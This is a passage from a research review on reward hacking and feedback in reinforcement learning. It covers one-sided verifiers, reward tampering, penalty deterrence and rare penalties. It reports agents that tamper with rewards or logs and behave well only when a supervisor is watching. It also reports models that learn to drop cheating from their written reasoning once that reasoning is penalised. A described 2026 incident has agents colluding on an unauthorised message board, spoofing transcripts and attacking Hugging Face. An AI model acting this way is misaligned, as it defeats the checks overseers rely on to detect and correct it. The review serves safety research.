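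The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other model on new tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on that gap. False passes made up about 15% of the rewards early in training, and that share hardly changed. The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and the study found no sign that training taught it to write more of them. Two other small models trained for 800 steps gave the same result, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase for one of them.

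These results are compatible with the collapses in the arithmetic task. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem there, so every false reward strengthened the same habit. A leaky test suite passes different wrong programs on different tasks, and a model has to find each one separately. Even on the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another.

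Correct programs also competed with the false passes, because both earned the same reward. All the passes were false in only about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when they planted an error that was hard to exploit. Their verifier approved any answer whose length was within a certain range. In most settings, the false-reward rate stayed below 30% and training only slowed down.

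Gupta and Joshi describe a case between these two extremes. When researchers replaced answer keys with a model's own wrong answers, the errors were specific to individual questions, and the model had no trigger to learn. Accuracy fell gradually, by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Leaky tests may do more harm when larger models are trained on longer tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compares two training runs that used the same 4,889 software tasks and differed only in their tests. The run with strengthened tests scored higher at every point of comparison, reaching 59.1 after 200 steps, while the run with the original tests had not exceeded 55.5 by step 350. Part of the benefit probably came from the training schedule, which retires a task once the model seems to have mastered it. By step 250, the schedule had retired 41% of tasks under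 the original tests and 29% under the strengthened tests, and some of those early retirements under the original tests were based on false passes.

*The Verification Horizon* reports a more serious divergence in training at a commercial laboratory, where the share of solutions that passed the tests could keep rising while the share that passed without a shortcut dropped sharply late in the run. The shortcuts included looking up the published fix, a habit that works on many tasks. The small models in the leaky-suite study were given only a short programming problem and had no published fix to look up.

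### Checks that only detect failure

A test suite's penalties can be useful even when its rewards are unreliable. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this difference. They call a verifier one-sided when nearly all its rejections are right but a substantial share of its approvals are wrong.

Before training, they measured this on five sets of problems. For programming, the verifier was the few public tests that come with each problem. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it checked that answers had the right format and used permitted values, but ignored the clues. For OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model looked for errors in its own answers. The last column of the table shows how much the new method, described below, improved on GRPO when the model had 16 attempts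 at each problem. All figures are for Qwen3-4B.

| Problems | Rejections that are right | Approvals that are wrong | Wrong answers caught | Gain over GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% | +3.4 |
| TACO | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% | +3.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% | +5.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% | +0.9 |

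The 100% figures for the three programming sets are true by definition. The researchers count a program as correct if it passes the full test suite, which includes the public tests, so a program that fails a public test cannot count as correct. This measurement will not reveal a defective public test.

One-sidedness can also disappear as the model improves. Suppose a judge catches 12.5% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 0.5% of correct ones. If half of the model's answers are correct, 96% of the rejections are right, but that share falls to 57% when 95% of the answers are correct. If a verifier never rejects a correct answer, all of its rejections remain right as the model improves.

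*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and experts check whatever the verifier passes. Its definition requires the verifier first to keep its false-penalty rate below a set limit, and then to reject as many wrong candidates as possible within that limit. The false-penalty rate is calculated over correct solutions only, so it does not depend on how many of the candidates are correct.

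### Learning only from rejections

Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO, lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly raises that of approved ones. It uses the fading penalty that Zhang and colleagues developed for making models forget, and multiplies it by a weight for each group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPO}} = \left(\frac{k}{G}\right)^{\gamma} \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i:\,r_i=0} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(y_i)$$

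G is the number of attempts, k is the number the verifier approved, and the sum covers the rejected attempts. The exponent γ is normally 1, which makes the weight equal to the share of attempts approved. The penalty fades slowly at the setting the researchers used (β = 0.1). By the formula, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely is still pushed down with 77% of the original strength.

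The group weight is used because a penalty doesn't show which answer should replace the rejected one. If the verifier rejects all 16 attempts, the model has shown no sign of a better answer, and the weight is zero. If it approves 4 and rejects 12, the penalties total 12 × 0.25 = 3. If it approves 12 and rejects 4, they total 4 × 0.75, which is also 3. Without the group weight, the totals would be 16, 12 and 4, so the hardest problems would dominate training. Adding the weight improved Qwen3-8B's results on all five problem sets by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

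NOPO reduces the influence of false approvals but does not remove it. A single false approval in a group switches on the penalties for the other attempts, and some of the probability they lose goes to the falsely approved answer. A trigger such as "python" would never receive a penalty. On CodeContests, though, the share of approvals that were wrong fell from 20.7% before training to 16.6% after NOPO, while it rose after GRPO.

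The results on CodeContests depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once. Weighted-REINFORCE is the method from Zhu and colleagues that reduces rewards to one-tenth of their usual strength.

| Attempts | Untrained | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 22.4 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 40.6 |
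| 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 63.6 | 67.0 |

With one attempt, GRPO scored more than 10 points above NOPO, which barely improved on the untrained model. With four attempts the two were level, and with 512 NOPO led by more than 18 points. GRPO's single-attempt lead makes sense because about four in five approvals on these problems were correct, and NOPO discards the direct reward for all approvals. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's.

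GRPO is therefore the better choice for a user who will see only one answer. A model that solves a problem once in 512 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A one-sided verifier cannot do that reliably, but it can discard many of the failures, leaving fewer candidates for a person or a test that uses more resources to examine. The wider range of solutions could also help in later training, since a model can learn from a correct answer only if it sometimes produces one.

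It is less clear that NOPO's advantage comes from avoiding false rewards. If it did, NOPO should gain most where approvals are least reliable. But it gained more on CodeContests, where a fifth of approvals were wrong, than on TACO, where nearly two thirds were wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that penalties preserve the variety of a model's outputs even when every verdict is correct, and this effect may explain much of NOPO's lead when the model gets many attempts.

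NOPO was weakest where the verifier caught few failures. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-4B flagged only 12.5% of its wrong answers, and NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points. Qwen3-8B flagged 8.8%, and NOPO trailed GRPO by 0.5 points. Even if the rejections are reliable, NOPO has little to learn from when there are so few. But the gain did not rise steadily with the share of failures caught. The ZebraLogic verifier caught only about a third of them, and NOPO still gained 5 points.

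In these main comparisons, Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, although the training never used the full test suites or answer keys. NOPO's advantage carried over to other problems. After training on CodeContests, it averaged 29.5% on three other programming sets with 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model. The runs were short, at most 150 steps. Long training with mostly negative updates could make the model's entropy grow out of control, so the researchers watched for this and evaluated the last version saved before it happened.

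## Forged rewards and evaded penalties

A learner can corrupt its feedback by gaining rewards it did not earn or by avoiding penalties it deserved. When a single test suite supplies both, one action often does both. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test removes a fail and gains a pass. When tests supply the rewards and a separate monitor supplies the penalties, the agent has to forge a test result to gain the reward and separately evade the monitor to avoid the penalty.

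Either kind of corruption can happen with or without tampering.

| | Judge and records left intact | Feedback process altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned approval | A program stores the tests' expected outputs | An agent rewrites the script that reports the result |
| Avoided disapproval | An agent leaves its cheating out of the text a monitor reads | An agent deletes the log before the monitor reads it |

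Better judgement would catch the exploitable errors in the middle column, but it would not help with the cases in the last column, where the verdict never arrives or the evidence is false.

### Tampering as a causal path

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to analyse reward tampering. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, connecting an agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables. An agent has an incentive to bring about an event if it is able to and the event raises its observed reward. It can therefore have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive, because the influence along it might be zero.

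Their running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds only. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal})$$

The two Θs are switches on tiles inside the grid, each set to +1 or −1. The right settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the switches start reversed. Stepping on the user's tile corrects both, and stepping on a switch flips it.

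With the right settings, one diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step. If the agent flips the diamond switch and avoids the user, both switches are set to +1, so a diamond and a rock together earn 2, although the designers value that outcome at 0. An agent that maximises observed reward therefore flips the switch and collects everything. The diagram shows the intended path from action to grid state to reward, and the tampering path from action to switch to reward.

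Everitt and colleagues distinguish several targets of tampering. An agent that flips a switch tampers with the reward function, while one that avoids the user tampers with feedback by preventing a correction the designers were counting on. In a more elaborate version, an agent could replace an update from its manufacturer with one of its own.

An agent that tampers with inputs gives the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In a variant of the example, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera, and the reward function counts the pictures. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a similar test in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. The agent can make all the plants look watered by putting a bucket over its head. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a kind of gaming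 because the reward program still works as written, so the line between tampering and exploiting a flaw is not sharp.

### Designs that remove the incentive

The incentive depends on how the agent evaluates its plans.

| What the agent uses to evaluate a plan | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will observe | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its present reward function, taking into account that a changed function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
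| Its present reward function, planning as if that function would also guide all its later actions | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| The user's true preferences, which it infers from what the user does | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

The agents in the second and third rows score every imagined future with the current switch settings, so they gain nothing directly by flipping a switch. The agent in the second row still resists correction, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. This resistance is itself a safety problem. The agent in the third row ignores how correction would change its later behavior, so it has no reason to protect or change its settings.

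These results hold only if the reward function influences the world solely through the agent's actions. This condition fails if, for example, other people inspect the function before deciding whether to cooperate with the agent, which would give the agent a reason to change what they see. Rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on the switches as such. For the agent in the second row, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will behave.

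The last agent in the table has one incentive left, which is to learn more about what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues note that this is usually desirable but could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. The design also needs a correct account of how the user's behaviour relates to their preferences, which the agent cannot learn from its own data.

One remedy for input tampering is to base rewards on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its raw observations. An agent that has taped a picture to its camera can still believe the goal area is empty. The remedy works if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the true state of the task and the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

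Another remedy is a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input and gives reward only if every action so far fits a policy that does the task. It is mostly of theoretical interest, since programming that policy directly would usually be easier. It also fails against tampering with the reward function, because once the agent has replaced the function, the original can no longer penalize it, and any penalty has to come from something the agent has not altered.

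Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to turn these designs into practical algorithms and test them. Methods such as GRPO are closest to the first row of the table because they reinforce whatever the training software records as reward, including anything it records after the learner has interfered.

### Blocking a penalty or keeping a reward

One argument against relying on penalties is that they give an agent a reason to disable the penalty channel, whereas rewards give it a reason to keep the reward channel working and control it. Suppose an agent does ten tasks and, without tampering, receives eight approvals and two disapprovals. The table shows its total score, counting a missing verdict as 0.

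| Scores for approval and disapproval | No tampering | All verdicts blocked | All verdicts replaced by approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 and −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The penalised agent in the second row does gain from blocking the channel, as argued. Its score rises from −2 to 0, which is as much as it could get by forging every verdict. But this gain depends on the training software scoring a missing verdict as 0. If the software scored it as −1, the second row would become −2, −10 and 0. Each of these scores is 10 less than the corresponding score in the first row, so the two agents would have identical incentives.

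Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observed language models evading penalties without any tampering. They trained the models with GRPO to cross an island to a goal, with a penalty of 1 for each step. Falling into the water ended the episode and therefore the penalties. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, since that led to a smaller total penalty than wandering without finding the goal. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal reliably, but other runs of the same model did not.

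The claim about rewards is also correct but incomplete. The agent in the first row would lose 8 points without its reward channel, so it has a reason to keep the channel, but not necessarily to keep it accurate. It gains 2 points by forging approvals, the same amount that the penalised agent gains by blocking. It also has a reason to stop anybody from repairing the channel afterwards.

The argument is stronger if blocking a message is easier than forging one. A digital signature can make an approval hard to forge, but it cannot ensure that a penalty arrives. Blocking is a greater risk when a monitor reports only problems, because the software cannot distinguish a blocked report from the absence of a problem. If every attempt requires a signed verdict, the software will detect a missing one. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will remain effective indefinitely as agents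 become more capable.

Penalties also have an advantage. An agent that already receives the highest possible score has no reason to tamper, and a penalised agent can keep that score by never being at fault, provided the judge makes no mistakes. False penalties remove this advantage. If both disapprovals in the table are errors, the agent cannot avoid them by working better and can raise its score only by tampering. Two wrongly withheld approvals would have the same effect on the agent in the first row. Random errors mostly slow learning, as the earlier formulas showed, but they also give an agent capable of tampering a reason to do it.

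### When a penalty deters

Suppose misconduct brings a gain g, the penalty for it is F, and the chance of detection is p. Compared with behaving well, misconduct is worth

$$g - pF$$

so the penalty deters only if pF is greater than g. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, misconduct is worth −1 when the chance of detection is 0.5 and +0.6 when it is 0.1. The break-even point is 0.25. If detection also cancels the gain, the break-even point drops to 0.2.

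False penalties weaken deterrence. If well-behaved agents are penalised with probability q, they face an expected penalty of qF, so the penalty deters misconduct only if (p − q)F is greater than g. The difference p − q is the index J from the discussion of random errors, since p is the chance of rejecting bad behaviour and q the chance of rejecting good behaviour. With detection at 0.5 and false penalties at 0.3, a penalty of 4 no longer deters misconduct that gains 1, because misconduct still yields 0.2 more than good behaviour on average.

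A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but it also gives an agent more reason to evade detection. If misconduct gains the agent 1 and is detected at a rate of 0.1, a penalty of 20 gives it an expected value of −1. An agent that can cut the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 avoids an expected loss of 1.6 if the penalty is 4, and of 8 if it is 20. If it can cut the rate to zero, no penalty will deter it.

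Under GRPO, a larger penalty may not deter cheating even when the formula implies it should. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four behave well and score 0, and four cheat and score 1, minus F if caught. With a detection rate of 0.1, a penalty above 10 should deter cheating. But about 66% of such groups contain no caught attempt, and in those groups each cheating attempt gets an advantage of +1 regardless of F. In the remaining groups, dividing by the standard deviation limits how negative the advantages of caught attempts can be. Cheating therefore keeps an average advantage of about +0.5, however large the penalty. In this example, training discourages cheating only if the detection rate exceeds about 0.25.

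### The absent supervisor

Whether a penalty deters an agent depends on the chance of detection at the moment it acts, which can be very different from the average. Leike and colleagues illustrated this in 2017 with a grid called the absent supervisor. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. On the short route, it crosses a tile where it loses another 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the total for each route.

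| Route | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent |
|---|---|---|
| Short, across the tile | 17 | 47 |
| Long, around it | 41 | 41 |

The short route, which crosses the tile, earns 6 points more than the long one but risks a 30-point penalty. A detection rate above 0.2 should therefore be enough to deter the agent, and the supervisor is present half the time. If the agent could not see the supervisor, the penalty would work, because the short route would average 32 points and the long one 41. But the agent can see the supervisor, so its chance of being penalised is either 1 or 0 when it chooses a route. The policy that earns the most reward is to go around the tile when the supervisor is present and cross it otherwise, for an average of 44 points. The designers' own measure deducts 30 points for every crossing, supervised or not, and by that measure the policy averages only 29.

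Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. They compare the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. Among other things, they suggest randomised inspection. In this grid, inspections would need to cover just over a fifth of the episodes, as long as the agent could not tell which ones were inspected.

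Çağatan and Zhao gave a text version of the grid to four language models that had not trained on it. All four preferred the short route with or without a supervisor. This is weak evidence about evasion because the prompt did not mention the penalty. Their training experiments are more informative. After GRPO, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model earned about 25 points by the observed reward and 10 by the designers' measure. A 14-billion-parameter model, whose training had not fully converged, earned about 40 and 25 on the same two measures.

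If the routes are worth what the table shows, a model that always took the short one would average 32 points. The larger model scored 40, which implies that it often avoided the tile under supervision. Its two scores differ by 15, the gap expected if it crossed the tile in every unsupervised episode. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the models settled on the shortcut before discovering the safe route. That explanation fits the smaller models better than the larger one, which seems to have found the safe route and used it mainly when it could be penalized.

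*Parenting* (2019), an early response to the problem, describes an agent that learned from 50 queries to a supervisor and received no feedback of any kind on actions the supervisor did not see. In 96 of 100 trials, its policy was still optimal after the supervisor left, and in the other four it walked into a wall. In the original grid, by contrast, the agent kept earning rewards for speed while nobody was there to penalise it. With both signals withheld, the agent gains nothing from the supervisor's absence, but it must then apply what it learned under supervision to situations that may look different.

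### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use this text to look for cheating. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises research that OpenAI published in 2025 on a model that sometimes ended its tests early to appear to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

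Such a monitor could also supply penalties during training, but a model can usually avoid them much more easily by leaving a sentence out of its reasoning than by giving up the shortcut. Suppose the monitor catches exactly the shortcuts that the model mentions. The chance of detection is then 1 or 0, as in the absent supervisor grid, except that here the learner chooses which. When OpenAI's researchers penalised another model's reasoning during training, the model cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. They advised developers against strong penalties on reasoning.

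Google reported a similar pattern in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a run where training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

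For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were about 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. These figures are rough because Google may have counted signs of shortcuts differently from shortcuts themselves. Still, anyone judging by the vocabulary alone would have concluded that cheating had more than halved.

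In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

A model's reasoning can be incomplete even without such pressure. Naru News also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only about one time in four. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore miss a good deal, and penalizing the reasoning can train the model to reveal less.

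### Agents that interfered with their own grading

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, attempted both kinds of corruption. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the conclusions of two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, after six days at OpenAI. According to a summary by the Redwood researcher (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and some of their attempts involved tampering with logs.

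About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but helped each other through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt describes the attack as an offshoot of the cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

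An AI can forge approval by getting a scorer to accept a cheat. It can also do this by tampering with logs, which damages the evidence needed for a later penalty. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. A developer who penalised only the misconduct visible in such transcripts would miss whatever the spoofed ones concealed.

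## Rare penalties, silence and ratings from users

A penalty can fail to reach a learner even if nobody interferes with it, because the event that triggers it is rare. Suppose an action earns an agent 1 point each time, but about once in 10,000 times it causes a disaster that costs 50,000 points. The action is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points on average, so the penalty easily meets the condition for deterrence. But an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the disaster first, and the chance that 10,000 attempts pass without one is

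$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

The table shows what the agent would conclude from its own record.

| Disasters in 10,000 attempts | Probability | Average score per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +1 |
| 1 | 37% | −4 |
| 2 | 18% | −9 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −14 or lower |

The score correctly averages −4 over many training runs, but a developer may have only one run. The agent must make about 30,000 attempts before the chance of at least one disaster reaches 95%. The agent can also miss a rare reward, and with it an improvement. Missing a rare penalty is worse here, because the small gains keep reinforcing the dangerous action.

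A larger penalty does not make the disaster more likely to appear in training, and in group-relative training it may not discourage the disaster more strongly when it appears. With eight attempts per group, about one group in 1,250 contains a disaster. Suppose that in one of these groups four attempts succeed and score 1, three fail and score 0, and the disaster scores −1,000. The disaster gets an advantage of −2.65, which is the lowest possible value in a group of eight, so a score of −1,000,000 would have the same effect. The successes and the ordinary failures all get about +0.38, because the disaster's score is so low that the difference between 1 and 0 becomes negligible.

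### Blocking the disaster and keeping the penalty

For some tasks, even one disaster during training is unacceptable. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early solution, in which a person watches the agent and blocks any catastrophic action before it takes effect. The person substitutes a safe action, and the agent receives a penalty for the blocked one.

The researchers tested this on three Atari games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, for example, the agent was not allowed to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. They watched each agent for about four and a half hours, then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions and take over from them. They set the Blocker to stop an action whenever its output was uncertain, accepting some false penalties to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

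Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the agent must not lose a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

For comparison, the researchers also trained agents that received penalties but could still carry out the catastrophic action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. To find out why, they measured how often an agent with a Blocker still attempted a catastrophe in Pong.

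| Agent's behaviour | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions with some randomness | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Always chooses its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Randomness alone could not explain the attempts, since they continued when the agent always took its top-rated action. They stopped completely only when the agent also stopped learning. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. An agent that avoids a catastrophe no longer receives the penalty for it, and updates from ordinary play gradually overwrite what it learned from the penalty. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

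The Blocker had its own weakness in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets an agent replay part of the first level and score more points than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer, where the Blocker apparently did not recognise the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled training examples, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

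Rarity also makes the human labour expensive. The researchers estimate the time a person must spend watching as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. If one observation in 10,000 were catastrophic, the same formula would give 11 days. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the figure was about one in 100,000, which would mean more than 110 days of watching. A competent agent is therefore much more expensive to supervise this way than a beginner. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that deliberately look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them.

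Researchers still train robots with human interventions, and they now get more information from each one. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method that counts the start of an intervention as a negative reward, and another that also stores the person's corrective actions as training examples. These corrections show the robot what to do instead, which a penalty cannot. The paper's own method trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

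### What silence means

A person who watches every frame and does not intervene has in effect judged the action acceptable. In most other settings, silence is harder to interpret because it may mean approval, disapproval, or that nobody was paying attention. Recording silence as 0 does not make it neutral if the other possible scores are 0 and 1, as the example of attempts without a verdict showed.

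In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues studied how people use silence when they train an agent. Participants taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield by rewarding or punishing its moves. The researchers sorted participants by whether they responded to more than half of the correct moves and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones.

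| Trainer's strategy | Participants | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to both correct and wrong moves | 93 | Little |
| Mostly rewards correct moves | 125 | The move was wrong |
| Mostly punishes wrong moves | 6 | The move was correct |
| Rarely responds | 3 | Little |

More than half of the participants mostly gave rewards, so for them silence usually meant disapproval. To use this information, Loftin and colleagues model a trainer who misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after a move that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. Then

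$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose a trainer misjudges one move in five, rewards 90% of the moves that seem correct and punishes only 10% of those that seem wrong. The trainer then stays silent after 26% of correct moves and 74% of wrong ones. If half of all moves are correct, a move followed by silence has a 26% chance of being correct, compared with 80% for a rewarded move. Silence from this trainer is almost as informative as a reward. If the trainer instead responds to 90% of both kinds of move, silence carries no information.

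The first experiment compared three learning algorithms. Two averaged feedback as numbers, but one ignored silence and the other counted it as 0. The third treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which move the trainer wanted. With the third algorithm, the dog learned every correct move in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two. Silence did not contribute to this gain, because the third algorithm assumed that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after correct and wrong moves.

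The second experiment tested the use of silence directly. A new version of the algorithm inferred each trainer's strategy by checking which moves had drawn a response in situations where it had already learned the correct move. It reached a perfect result in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that assumed a balanced strategy. Many people dropped out of both experiments, and only 26 of the 43 participants in the second finished training at least one dog. Still, the result makes sense, since most of these participants were dog trainers, who were especially likely to give rewards and withhold punishments.

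### Trainers who prefer to praise

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) had already reported the preference for rewards. In the study, 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by using a mouse to send it positive or negative messages. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, which counted against the researchers' initial explanation that the praise reflected the robot's improvement.

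They suggest two explanations. People may have treated the robot as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it. Fifteen of the 18 participants also rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot to pick it up. The learning algorithm could only treat this praise as approval of what the robot had just done.

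Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same bias in two of their earlier experiments, where 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of those trainers rewarded their agents more than they punished them even though the agents played Tetris very badly.

Excess praise can stop an agent from finishing its task. If a person praises an agent at most steps, there is probably a loop that earns it more praise than punishment each time round. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise, so the agent can earn more by repeating the loop. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. The same problem arose in the maze, where a reward for every step made wandering the best policy.

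Suppose an agent earns an average of 0.5 points per step by walking in a loop, and rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay. Walking the loop forever is worth 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 points. In one task, the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Even if the trainer gave a full point of praise for each step, that route would be worth only about 17 points.

To test this, the researchers took feedback models learned from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill, and had new agents maximise the predicted praise. When future praise counted as much as immediate praise, all 19 agents did as badly as the task allowed. When future praise was discounted by 1% per step, 18 of the 19 still did. The researchers watched five of the failing agents, and all five were going in loops.

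They then had 42 people train agents in real time in a small maze. The more weight an agent gave to future praise, the less often it reached the goal, and 35 of the 42 sets of feedback contained at least one loop of moves that earned more praise than punishment. One participant noticed that the reward key had little effect on the agent and only the punishment key worked.

An agent that considers only the immediate reward avoids the loops, but its trainer has to guide it step by step. In a later article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone instead returned the agent to the start when it reached the goal. It continued to collect reward, so finishing the task no longer cut that reward off. Agents that planned far ahead could then learn the maze. But the problem came back when the agent updated its estimates mainly for places near its current position, as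 many practical algorithms do.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why people create such loops. In its example, an owner wants a dog to follow a garden path to the house and gives it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. A dog that takes the biscuits as information about the correct route will learn to go to the house, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible will walk back and forth on the path and never go in.

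The owner could prevent the dog from looping for biscuits by giving one only at the door, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain. People who thought of the dog as maximising biscuits should make one of these changes once it began to loop. In three sets of experiments with virtual dogs, however, people strongly tended to use feedback to communicate which actions were correct. Their praise made sense as a message, but most reinforcement learning algorithms treat praise as a quantity to maximise.

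### A heart for one message in a thousand

Companies that train chatbots on their users' reactions face a similar mismatch, but far more responses get no feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that used "Love" reactions, the heart emojis users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's responses. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

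The researchers collected a million examples and labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They included enough of the rare responses with hearts to make up 10% of the data. They then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability of a heart.

A label of 0 in this data accurately records what the user did, but it is almost useless for judging the response. If half of all responses are good, and users give hearts to 0.2% of the good ones and none of the bad ones, a response without a heart still has a 49.95% chance of being good. Inferring each user's strategy, as Loftin and colleagues did, would be difficult because a typical user leaves so few reactions.

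A reward model can still learn from a million such labels, but it learns which responses attract hearts. If people never give hearts to bad responses, the probability is

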